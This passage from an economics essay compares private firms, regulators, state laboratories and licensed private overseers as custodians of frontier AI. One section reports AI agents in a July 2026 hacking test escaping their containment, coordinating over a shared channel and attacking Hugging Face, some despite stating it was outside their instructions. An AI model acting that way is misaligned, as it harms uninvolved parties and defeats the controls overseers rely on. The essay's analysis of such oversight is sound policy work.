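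They also have an argument for public ownership that doesn't depend on θ. If a private company owned a country's nuclear weapons, it could hold out for more money in an emergency, like the embassy contractor in Williamson's example. A general could try something similar, but the government could dismiss him as soon as it suspected him. It would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against a private company, and by then it might be too late.

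Frontier AI weakens this argument, because a government can act early without owning anything. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes how, in June 2026, the United States required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models for everyone. The law firm Spencer Fane says the government acted under its export-control powers and later negotiated the return of the model. Export-control law had given the state some residual control over a privately owned system, but that control was clumsy, since a rule about foreigners also cut off Americans.

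### Competition, reputation and the missing buyer

Competition can solve the quality problem completely if customers can judge quality and pay for it themselves. A supplier that lowers quality then has to accept a lower price. Hart and colleagues think this makes a strong case for letting private schools compete for pupils who have state-funded vouchers. They find the case weaker for hospitals, because patients often can't tell when a hospital has withheld care to save money.

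Their discussion of prisons is a closer comparison with AI. They argue against letting convicts choose their own prison, because prisons would then compete by tolerating drugs, gangs and perhaps easy escapes. Some AI customers might likewise prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, whatever the harm to outsiders.

Competition may work better for everyday failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies pay for their own safety training, and competition pushes them to spend more on it than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer also gains from safer models, since the agencies will pay higher fees for them. But it may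 still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of the improvement.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises safety investment, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. Reputation is a poor safeguard against a disaster that happens once, because it depends on customers seeing the failures and being able to go elsewhere afterwards.

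The 1997 model assumes a buyer that wants the whole benefit of quality and can pay for it. When a company finds a way to make a prison safer, the government pays half of what the improvement is worth. A chatbot that millions of people use has no such buyer. Customers may pay for a model that gives fewer wrong answers, but they have little reason to pay for a lower risk of an epidemic in another country. In the worked example, if the developer received nothing for improving safety, public ownership would do better at any θ above 0.11.

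Even the quarter share in the table may be too high for exploratory safety research, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts developers will undersupply, much as Arrow predicted for invention. Public ownership is one remedy, but a government could also pay for the research or reward useful results while leaving the developer in private hands.

Governments buy some AI, and *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes how their purchasing standards can influence suppliers that want government contracts. A safer model built for a ministry might also reach ordinary customers. But the paper says that standards for AI would need generally accepted measures of safety, and the contract was incomplete because such measures were lacking. Tillipman thinks the American government has failed to secure adequate audit rights even in its own AI contracts.

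When no buyer contracts for safety on the public's behalf, regulation can partly fill that role. Hart and colleagues treat a regulatory policy as another incomplete contract, and Hart describes a government's contract with a private electricity company as an attempt to regulate how the company treats its customers. An AI statute would similarly regulate how developers treat the public. It could forbid some dangerous shortcuts, but it wouldn't pay developers for improvements that nobody had thought to require.

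### Recent work on AI and control rights

Few recent applications of incomplete contract theory to AI address developers' safety work. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies the theory to whether a platform or its user should control an AI agent that acts through the user's account. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies it to what a specialist AI company should own when it depends on a larger platform for customers. In both, people invest less when someone else can later change the terms. A developer that expected the government to take over its model could likewise invest less in long-term safety research, and in everything else.

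The closest arguments about safety concern who controls the developers. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, opposed OpenAI's plan to transfer control of its most advanced AI from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. Obsolete reports that Hart signed the letter and that it opposed the plan however much compensation the nonprofit received. This fits the 1997 model, in which a payment divides the surplus but only control changes behaviour. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) reports that the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the for-profit's whole board after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

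Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that such rights protect the public as well as they appear to. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave formal power to outsiders with no financial stake. But investors, technology companies and founders control the money, computing power and knowledge that the developer needs, so they can still pressure those outsiders. An outsider who sincerely wants safety may give way if the company would otherwise fail. Weiss adds that outsiders know less than the founders, so they may miss dangers that the founders would have noticed.

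Employees' threats to leave are a problem for the 1997 model, in which an owner who refuses permission gets his way. Altman's return showed that a board may have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive but be unable to keep him out. A minister in charge of a state laboratory could face the same threat from her researchers, and might approve a shortcut to stop them leaving.

The law that set up such a laboratory would be an incomplete contract too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that Congress can't easily anticipate the many choices involved in building and using AI in government, let alone settle them in advance. The right to make the remaining choices would pass to the president and the laboratory's officials, whom the basic model assumes are benevolent.

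## Accidents under private control, abuse under state control, and losses that cannot be undone

Hart and colleagues left out the danger that officials might turn a state laboratory's models against the government's critics. One of those colleagues, Andrei Shleifer, later wrote *The New Comparative Economics* (2003) with Djankov, Glaeser and others. It puts this kind of danger on the same graph as the harm that private people do to each other, calls the two "dictatorship" and "disorder", and examines how much of one a society should accept to reduce the other.

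### Disorder and dictatorship

Disorder is the risk that private people will take or damage what belongs to others, through theft, violence, accidents, broken agreements or monopoly prices. Dictatorship is the risk that the state and its agents will do so. It includes cases where businesses use the state, as when a regulator helps established firms keep out new ones. Corruption can be either. A factory owner who bribes an inspector to overlook a dangerous machine adds to disorder, while an official who invents a harmful rule to sell exemptions adds to dictatorship.

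In frontier AI, the harm from a model that escapes during a company's test is a loss from disorder. Losses from dictatorship include the harm done when a ministry uses a model to track its opponents, or when a regulator writes expensive testing rules to protect the largest developer from competition.

Djankov and colleagues plot losses from dictatorship on the horizontal axis and losses from disorder on the vertical axis, both measured against a world where property is perfectly secure. Their "institutional possibility frontier" is a curve joining the best arrangements a society can manage. Along this curve, a society can reduce disorder only by accepting more dictatorship. They assume that each increase in state power prevents less disorder than the one before, though they admit exceptions. Price controls, for example, can increase both losses, because officials set prices to suit their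 friends, and customers resort to bribes and queues.

Four strategies for controlling business lie along the curve, in order of increasing state power. Djankov and colleagues illustrate them with a company that sells shares and might lie about its finances:

- **Market discipline.** Investors rely on the company's need for a good reputation.
- **Private litigation.** Investors who think the company cheated them can sue.
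- **Regulation.** An agency decides what companies must disclose, inspects their books and punishes those that break the rules.
- **State ownership.** The state takes over the inspection, disclosure and sale of shares.

Governments can also combine regulation with private lawsuits. A law can specify what a company must disclose and let investors enforce it in court. Investors will find it easier to prove that the company left out a required fact than that it was negligent, and a bribed judge has less room to excuse the omission. A statute could require AI developers to publish certain test results and let injured people sue over omissions.

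### Finding the point of least loss

Both losses are measured in the same units, so the best arrangement is the one with the smallest total loss. On the graph, it lies where a line sloping down at 45 degrees just touches the curve, because the total is the same everywhere on such a line. At that point, a small increase in losses from dictatorship would reduce losses from disorder by the same amount.

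The next table gives invented figures for two countries, one with strong courts, a free press and an open government, and one with none of these. Each sum lists the loss from dictatorship first and the loss from disorder second.

| Strategy | Accountable state | Unaccountable state |
|---|---|---|
| Market discipline | 1 + 40 = 41 | 2 + 48 = 50 |
| Private litigation | 3 + 28 = 31 | 8 + 40 = 48 |
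| Regulation | 8 + 17 = 25 | 22 + 33 = 55 |
| State ownership | 20 + 11 = 31 | 50 + 28 = 78 |

The accountable state should regulate, because moving from litigation to regulation adds 5 units of loss from dictatorship and removes 11 from disorder, while going on to state ownership would add 12 and remove only 6. The unaccountable state should stop at litigation, because regulation would add 14 units and remove only 7. Even then, its total loss is almost twice the accountable state's. Djankov and colleagues use the term civic capital for whatever determines how good a society's options are. They write that Sweden could try extreme laissez-faire or experiment with socialism and still get decent results, while property in Albania would be insecure under any balance between dictatorship and disorder.

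Some economists conclude that many developing countries regulate too much, partly because colonial powers left them with legal systems that suited the colonisers. Countries that regulate new businesses more heavily have larger unofficial economies and no measurable gain in product quality. These are correlations, and people may work unofficially for other reasons. Still, a government that copied another country's AI licensing law could acquire powers that its own courts cannot check.

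A weak state shouldn't always do less, however. In the 12th and 13th centuries, French local notables could bend any local institution to their advantage, while the English king controlled his whole country. Djankov and colleagues argue that France therefore did better with judges employed by the state, and England could leave more to juries. The French state was weak because private people were too strong, which is a reason for more central power, whereas an unaccountable government is a reason for less.

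They explain the growth of American regulation between 1887 and 1917 in a similar way. Railways and other large firms maimed workers and passengers, then hired better lawyers than the victims could afford or bribed the judges. New technology had increased disorder, and additional state power did more to reduce it than before.

Frontier AI could have the same effect. If it doubled every loss from disorder in the accountable country, regulation and state ownership would tie at 42. But it could also make surveillance and repression cheaper. If losses from dictatorship doubled as well, regulation would again be best, at 50 against 62 for state ownership. The ranking therefore depends on whether AI adds more to the damage private people can do or to the damage officials can do.

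### Corruption as the price of intervention

*The Choice Between Market Failures and Corruption* (Acemoglu and Verdier, 2000) models one of the costs of state power. In the model, everybody starts as an entrepreneur who produces output worth *y* and can produce cleanly at an extra cost of *e*. If everybody did so, each person would gain β from the cleaner surroundings. β is larger than *e*, so everyone would be better off, but each entrepreneur saves *e* by staying dirty whatever the others do.

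The government can hire some people as inspectors, who then produce nothing, and each of them can visit one business. It can subsidise clean businesses and fine dirty ones, but a fine can't exceed *y*, because that is all the entrepreneur has. If the inspectors are honest, intervention is worthwhile when:

β > e + √(ye)

Suppose that *y* is 100 and *e* is 25. The benefit β then has to exceed 75, and a third of the population become inspectors. That share is unrealistically high because each inspector can visit only one business, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it.

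Corrupt inspectors can sell a good report to a dirty business or threaten a clean one with a bad report. What the business stands to gain or lose is the fine, *T*, plus the subsidy, *s*. An inspector can extract a share σ of this as a bribe. The government catches him with probability *q* and takes everything he has. He stays honest only if his wage, *w*, is high enough:

w ≥ σ(T + s)(1 − q)/q

If an inspector can extract the whole amount at stake and the government catches one corrupt inspector in three, his wage must be at least twice that amount to deter bribery. In the example, the government has to raise inspectors' pay from 50 to about 67 and hire 43% of the population as inspectors instead of 33%. Frequent inspections let it use smaller fines and subsidies, which leave less room for bribes. The next table shows average welfare per person, counting output, the cost of clean production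 and the benefit from it.

| Value of β | No intervention | Honest inspectors | Corruptible inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 110 | 94 |
| 120 | 100 | 130 | 111 |

When β is 90, intervention is worthwhile only if inspectors are honest, but when β is 120, it is worthwhile even if they are corruptible. Acemoglu and Verdier say that a larger and better-paid bureaucracy may be "the unavoidable price" of dealing with a market failure, even though an outsider might think that officials were enriching themselves.

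Those wages are high enough that nobody takes bribes. Acemoglu and Verdier then suppose that some inspectors are harder to catch than others. Keeping those few honest would mean paying every inspector more, so the best policy may be to tolerate some corruption. They think this could justify occasional corruption in rich countries' defence purchasing, but doubt it could justify the widespread corruption in the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, because the argument works only when few officials are corrupt.

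So AI licensing could still be worthwhile even if a few evaluators at the agency softened their reports in return for jobs at developers. But Acemoglu and Verdier assume that the government wants what is best for everybody and that only its employees cheat. Higher pay for inspectors would not restrain a president who wanted to use the agency against his enemies.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

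A break-in in July 2026 is a recent example of an accident under private control. According to OpenAI, the company was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show what the models could do. The models were running as agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves. They got past the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the decision to run the test.

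ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a shared channel, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's infrastructure and continued until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity and the company began shutting them down.

OpenAI describes the break-in as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. But ITWeb reports that some agents stated that the attack was outside their instructions and joined it anyway, while a few refused. "Accident" may therefore be the right word for the company's actions but a poor one for the agents'.

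How much warning the company had also matters. According to OpenAI's report, agents used the same software store to communicate in May and caused an outage by compromising it in early July. The company claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe, but that is its own judgement. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated for six days without payment, though they worked on OpenAI's premises.

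An analyst can learn a good deal about a custodian from one case. Suppose she thinks a private laboratory's chance of such a break-in is equally likely to be 5% or 50% a year. If a break-in happens within the first year, she should put about 91% probability on the higher figure. By Demsetz's reasoning, she has still learned almost nothing about a state laboratory. If the break-in happened because nobody yet knows how to contain such agents, both laboratories would be equally exposed, and the case would support better containment or fewer tests, whoever ran them. If it happened because the laboratory was hurrying to launch before a rival, a state laboratory might avoid it, unless its government was racing another country.

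### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes led to a dispute about what the state may do to a developer. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin lists these measures and calls the record offered to justify them "slim".

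The government had designated Anthropic a risk under two statutes, and the courts have disagreed. In August, Lin struck down the designation under one of them as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after calling it a risk. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

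In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter its model, Claude, to stop it from doing military work. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that its motives didn't matter under that statute. The ruling covers only work for the Defense Department. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so.

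Whether Anthropic could have interfered with the military's copy of Claude is still disputed. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

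The government's motive is also disputed, and the case's place on the graph depends on it. If Lin is right, the state used its power as a customer to punish a critic, which is a loss from dictatorship. If the government is right, it was guarding against disorder, because a supplier might have disabled a tool soldiers relied on. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, complains in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to that uncertainty. Lin and the government could both be partly right. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions in the other case, and a government can act out of spite against a company that really is an unreliable supplier.

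In this case, as with the export-control order of June, a state put heavy pressure on a laboratory that it doesn't own, and the first court took six months to rule on it. The case doesn't establish how often a government would abuse control of the models, because the Pentagon was a customer and didn't control them. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If some firms now give in quietly, no court will review the demands they accepted. Outsiders also won't hear of a break-in that a laboratory's staff fail to notice or decide to hide.

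### A catastrophe leaves no track record

Comparing institutions depends on watching how they perform and replacing those that do badly, but neither is possible with a catastrophe. A developer whose releases each carried a 9% chance of catastrophe would still complete 30 releases without one about once in 17 times. In the invented comparison of custodians, the unregulated firm had a 3% chance of catastrophe per generation and the licensed firm 2%. Over ten generations, the unregulated firm would avoid catastrophe 74% of the time and the licensed firm 82%, so ten generations without a catastrophe would hardly help to tell them apart.

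Smaller failures are more frequent, and they can substitute for the missing record of large ones if the two share causes. An agency could count how often AI agents get past the controls meant to contain them. But a developer could get very good at preventing the failures the agency counts and still be exposed to a kind nobody has seen.

Uncertainty about the probability of a catastrophe is no reason to ignore that probability or guess a moderate one. Suppose half the experts put the chance of catastrophe from a release at 0.1%, the other half put it at 10%, and there is no reason to trust one half more. The probability to use is the average, about 5%. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is about 50 units, almost all of it due to the more worried experts' estimate.

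Very large losses can also make up most of the expected loss even when they are unlikely. A model might have a 1% chance of causing 100 units of harm, a 0.2% chance of causing 1,000 and a 0.05% chance of causing 10,000. These contribute 1, 2 and 5 units to the expected loss, so the outcome that people understand least contributes the most. The economist Martin Weitzman made a formal version of this argument about climate change in 2009. Choosing a custodian on this basis is difficult because the 0.05% figure is little more than a guess, and a guess of 0.01% would reduce that contribution from 5 to 1.

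### Damage that a firm cannot pay for

A firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, but only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A $1 billion precaution that halved that chance would reduce the expected damage by $5 billion, so it would be well worth taking for society. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so the precaution would save it only $250 million in expected losses, and it will probably go without. A developer close to bankruptcy has even less to lose. Legal scholars call such firms judgment-proof because they can't pay a court's judgment in full.

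Compulsory liability insurance would increase the amount available, though hardly to $1 trillion. The developer's ability to pay also limits fines. Acemoglu and Verdier point out that if a government could impose unlimited fines, it would need hardly any inspectors, because a tiny chance of an infinite fine would deter everybody. Real governments can impose only limited fines, so they have to inspect more often. If a shortcut would save the developer $2 billion and the largest fine it could pay is $50 billion, inspectors must catch at least 4% of such shortcuts to deter it. If the shortcut would save $20 billion, they must catch at least 40%.

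Inspectors can also act before any harm occurs, which Djankov and colleagues list among the advantages of regulators. Damages awarded after an engineered epidemic would come too late for most victims, however much money the developer had. The developer's limited assets are a strong reason to prefer inspection to liability alone, but a weaker reason for state ownership. A state has more money than any company, but it can refuse to let people sue it, and it can't compensate the dead either.

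### The value of waiting

It can be worth giving something up to delay a decision that nobody can undo. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about building on wild land, and it applies well to publishing a model's weights. Suppose that publication would bring 20 units of benefit if the model is safe and 60 units of harm if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 20%. Publishing now is worth 4 units on average (16 units of expected benefit minus 12 of expected harm), so someone who looked only at that figure would publish.

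Now suppose that another year of tests would reveal whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would cut the benefit of a safe model from 20 to 15. The developer would publish only if the model proved safe, so waiting is worth 80% of 15, or 12 units. Being able to decide after the tests adds 8 units. This gain depends on how likely the tests are to settle the question. If the chance were only one in four, waiting would be worth 3 units, and publishing at once would be better.

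A company facing competition may be unable to delay releasing a model. If a rival launches while it waits, customers will use the rival's model, so society loses little from the delay but the company may lose its market. A public authority that could delay both companies would remove this pressure. The case for waiting also applies to the choice of custodian, because a government may find setting up a state laboratory as hard to reverse as publishing model weights.

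### State power that outlasts its purpose

Djankov and colleagues describe how rulers choose institutions that keep them in power, for example by giving their supporters jobs in state companies. At the extreme, socialism made a whole population economically dependent on a small elite. Removing such power can also do harm. When communist control of Russia collapsed, dictatorship declined sharply, but crime and corruption increased, and the unofficial economy grew to perhaps 40% of all economic activity.

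Peru was close to anarchy before Alberto Fujimori became president. He defeated a murderous guerrilla movement and restored growth, partly through corrupt deals that his intelligence chief struck with more than 100 members of the elite. Djankov and colleagues think this move towards dictatorship was probably efficient, given the alternatives. They credit the democratic process with eventually driving Fujimori out when he tried to consolidate his rule.

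That judgement depends heavily on how events in Russia turned out. In the same 2003 paper, they wrote that Russia had become a democratic, capitalist economy, and credited President Putin's early reforms with restoring order. Putin was still in power more than 20 years later. If economists who knew Russia well could misjudge how long a ruler would stay in power, people choosing an AI custodian should allow for the same mistake.

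How long a government's abuse lasts can matter more than how bad it is in any one year. Suppose an abusive government does 10 units of harm a year. If its opponents have a 10% chance of removing it each year, it will on average last ten years and do 100 units of harm. If the chance is 1%, it will on average last 100 years and do 1,000. Powerful AI could well reduce that chance. Dictators need soldiers, police officers and clerks, who sometimes refuse orders. A government that could replace them with AI systems would have less to fear from such refusals.

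State power usually grows slowly enough for people to resist it, while a dangerous model can spread within hours. Private power can also become entrenched. Djankov and colleagues cite research suggesting that Russian oligarchs with influence over the government preferred weak institutions because they could make more money under them. A company with a commanding lead in AI might likewise prefer a weak regulator and have the means to keep it weak.

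### Precaution and its own tail risks

Some people argue that a government shouldn't wait for proof of danger when a loss would be permanent and nobody knows how likely it is. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stricter version of this principle requires anyone who wants to take a risk to show first that the activity is safe. A frontier AI developer could then not release a model, or perhaps even train one, until a public body was satisfied that it was safe. It is reasonable to ask the companies for this evidence because they would gain from releasing too early, while outsiders would bear most of the harm.

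The standard reply is that precaution can also lead to unlikely but disastrous outcomes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that the strict version of the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids every option, including the precaution itself. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, and that a new model could help doctors save a tenth of them. Delaying the model by a year would lead to 20,000 more deaths on average. If the delay reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill a billion people by one in 10,000, it would prevent 100,000 deaths on average, but if it reduced the chance by one in 100,000, it would prevent only 10,000. The delay saves lives overall only if the reduction is greater than one in 50,000, and nobody can measure a probability that precisely.

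A precaution against one permanent loss can also make another more likely. Suppose private custody carries a 1% chance of an irreversible accident and a 0.1% chance of irreversible abuse by whoever controls the models. Moving all training to a single state laboratory might cut the chance of an accident to 0.6% but raise the chance of abuse to 0.7%. The total chance of a permanent disaster would then rise from about 1.1% to about 1.3%. If courts and the legislature could hold the chance of abuse to 0.3%, the total would instead fall to about 0.9%. Comparing worst cases wouldn't help a government choose, because the worst case is ruin under both custodians.

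Sunstein's objection is strong against a rule that forbids anything risky, but it doesn't show that all precautions are equally dangerous. A regulator that can delay a release for 90 days, but holds no copy of the model, can obstruct or extort a developer but can't use the model for surveillance, as a state laboratory could. A legislature could make the power to delay expire after a few years unless renewed, so that a return to private control remained possible. But legislators who fear the next model will probably renew the power each time, and by Pierson's reasoning each renewal would make it harder to remove.

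## Arrangements between private and state control

In many arrangements, a company builds the models and an outsider shares responsibility for them. For example, a regulator may be able to delay a release but hold no copy of the model. Some arrangements give the outsider only information, and others give it a veto.

### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) assesses the four tools that dominate American proposals. Disclosure requires a developer to report facts about its models, and registration requires it to enter the models on a government list. Licensing requires the developer to get official permission, and auditing requires an outsider to check the developer against a standard. The last column of the table follows the paper's analysis.

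| Tool | Who decides on a release | Who pays | What the government learns | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer | Mostly the developer | Whatever the developer reports | The agency lacks the expertise to verify the reports, or the law demands information that nobody can collect |
| Registration | The developer | The developer, and taxpayers for the register | That a model exists, with some basic facts | The criteria miss risky models, developers evade the list, or too many entries swamp the agency |
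| Licensing | A public agency | The developer and taxpayers | Whatever the agency asks for before approval | Nobody can define a standard that suits every use, or the cost shuts out smaller firms |
| Auditing | The developer, unless the law makes a passed audit a condition of release | Usually the developer | The auditor's findings, if the law requires the auditor to share them | The auditor depends on its client, and good audits are expensive |

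For each regulatory tool, Guha and colleagues ask whether the necessary technology exists and whether a government has the staff and powers to enforce the rule. For example, a legislature could order developers to watermark AI-written text with a hidden signal, but experts disagree about whether any text watermark is reliable. Guha and colleagues also warn against rules meant to achieve safety, accuracy, privacy and fairness all at once, because some of these goals conflict.

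Guha and colleagues' main example concerns biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which named four germs that might cause a pandemic and suggested ways to obtain them. The news encouraged calls for licensing. Guha and colleagues then found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They argued that controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might prevent more harm than controls on chatbots. Their argument adds custodians that most lists leave out, such as companies that sell DNA, which can refuse dangerous orders. But their comparison covers the chatbots of 2023, and researchers would have to repeat it for each new generation of models.

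Licensing is the most demanding of the four tools. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief on the same research, estimates that setting up an agency and its testing standards would take months, if not years, and warns that a few rich companies might end up as the only ones in the market. *AI Governance through Markets* cites research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs took a start-up's operating margin from 13% to −7%, which implies that compliance rose from 10% of its revenue to 30%. A company with a thousand times the revenue could pay the same bill with 0.03% of it. However, few start-ups train frontier models, so a licence that covered only the most capable models would spare most start-ups.

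A regulatory tool with feasibility problems will disappoint its supporters, but a country may still be better off with it. Suppose a register costs $10 million a year and developers keep 40% of dangerous models off it. If early warning about the other 60% prevents $30 million of expected harm a year, the register is worth having. Guha and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they end by suggesting ways to design better rules. They don't discuss whether Congress would pass those rules, and Williamson would count the difficulty of passing them as a cost of switching.

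### Overseers that developers must hire

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose the licensed private overseer listed in the first table of candidates. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate.

Hadfield and Clark start from two shortcomings of present policy. The first is that legislatures can't turn broad aims into technical requirements fast enough, so they leave the details to private standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of engineers from the companies that will use the standards. The second is that voters have too little control over the choices these bodies make. Private rules worked for steam boilers in 1836, when an institute in Philadelphia wrote safety rules, because everybody agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. People disagree much more about what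 counts as fair treatment by an algorithm, and Hadfield and Clark want voters to have some say in such choices. The public can't read many of the standards for free. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 of them, on condition that they didn't share them.

Under one proposal, a government sets the outcome it wants and licenses several private companies that can show they achieve it. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these companies, which writes rules, monitors the developer and can fine it. The government audits the overseers at taxpayers' expense and can suspend or revoke their licences. Competition should reward overseers that invent cheaper and better ways of checking, for instance by using AI to monitor AI.

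Under one arrangement for reducing the risk of biological weapons, a government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, whose staff try to make a model misbehave. A panel of experts would license the companies whose tests justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make such weapons. The panel would define "high confidence" and revise the definition with experience.

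The scheme depends on whether the government can tell which overseers do badly. With self-driving cars, it can count crashes. Catastrophes are too rare to give overseers a track record, so the panel in the weapons example has to judge their methods rather than their results, which makes the arrangement close to ordinary regulation with contractors.

Hadfield and Clark accept that a market with only two or three developers could hardly support competing overseers. They also expect supervision to be easier because a government would watch perhaps five or ten overseers instead of 1,000 companies. At the frontier, that advantage largely disappears. If six developers share three overseers, each overseer has two clients on average and loses half its income when one leaves. A developer can then press for leniency just by saying it is unhappy.

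Competing overseers could be only slightly more lenient than a public agency before the scheme became the worse option. In the invented comparison of custodians, compliance accounted for 4 of the licensed firm's 26 units of loss. If competition halved the loss from compliance, the overseers would do at least as well as a public agency as long as the chance of catastrophe rose from 2% to no more than 2.2%.

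Hadfield and Clark largely avoid the nirvana fallacy when they discuss their own proposal. They list capture, collusion and weak government supervision among its dangers, and admit that it can't supply the political will to regulate. They are harder on the alternative, writing that inventing technology for regulators is "just not what the public sector is good at" without comparing what public and private laboratories have produced.

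### What happened with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many financial rules treated a high rating as evidence of safety. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Hadfield and Clark use the agencies as a warning. Governments had deliberately shielded the agencies from liability for mistakes, and nobody formally supervised them.

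The evidence on who should pay is better. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, but Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) reports that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's in those years. Once it also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came in bonds where the agency had more to gain from pleasing the issuer. This compares two real arrangements for the same job, as Demsetz asked, and it counts against letting developers choose and pay their overseers.

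A common explanation for the switch away from charging investors is that they could copy one another's ratings without paying, much as Arrow would have predicted. The shared fund and lottery suggested earlier for AI testing contractors would avoid both problems. But developers could then no longer choose the cheapest competent overseer, so the scheme would lose much of the competition that was its main attraction.

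Bank supervisors worked for governments and also underestimated the danger, so the ratings disaster doesn't show that a public rating office would have done better. Hadfield and Clark's other warning is about a public agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, which relied heavily on Boeing to certify the company's own 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported weaknesses in the agency's oversight, which was badly underfunded. A legislature that underfunds checks on overseers may also underfund checks on developers.

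### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Hadfield and Clark would make oversight compulsory. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) keeps their idea of competing overseers but makes joining voluntary for developers. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety and security standards and audit each member developer once a year. A developer that passed its audit could not be sued when a customer misused its model, for instance to commit fraud.

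The protection wouldn't apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if a model escaped from the company's own computers and harmed somebody. Where it does apply, victims of misuse lose the right to sue a certified developer. The developer still decides whether to release a model. The private body sees the developer's internal practices, and the commission sees what it needs to renew or revoke the body's licence. Ball expects private donors to be willing to fund such bodies.

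Ball bases his case for the exchange on what he calls platform technologies. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a swindler used the telephone, and he thinks a developer of general intelligence can't be responsible for everything people do with it either. He adds that only about half of the money paid in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. He also argues that relying on lawsuits would leave judges and juries with no expertise to write the first AI safety standards. But telephone and electricity companies are also among the most heavily regulated in the country, as Ball acknowledges, while his certified developers would get legal protection without any duty to stay in the certification scheme.

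Ball wants developers' choices to serve as a market test between certification and ordinary liability, but they would be a poor test. Suppose that misuse of a model does $50 million of harm a year, every victim sues, and the developer pays $100 million, half of it for lawyers and administration. Society's total loss is $100 million, made up of the harm and the legal and administrative costs. If certification replaced the developer's payments with $10 million in audit costs, the developer would save $90 million by joining, even if certification did nothing to reduce the harm.

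If certification held the harm at $50 million, society's loss would fall to $60 million, and Ball would be right. If the developer became careless and the harm rose to $200 million, the loss would be $210 million. The developer would join in either case, so we could not tell from its decision which case was true.

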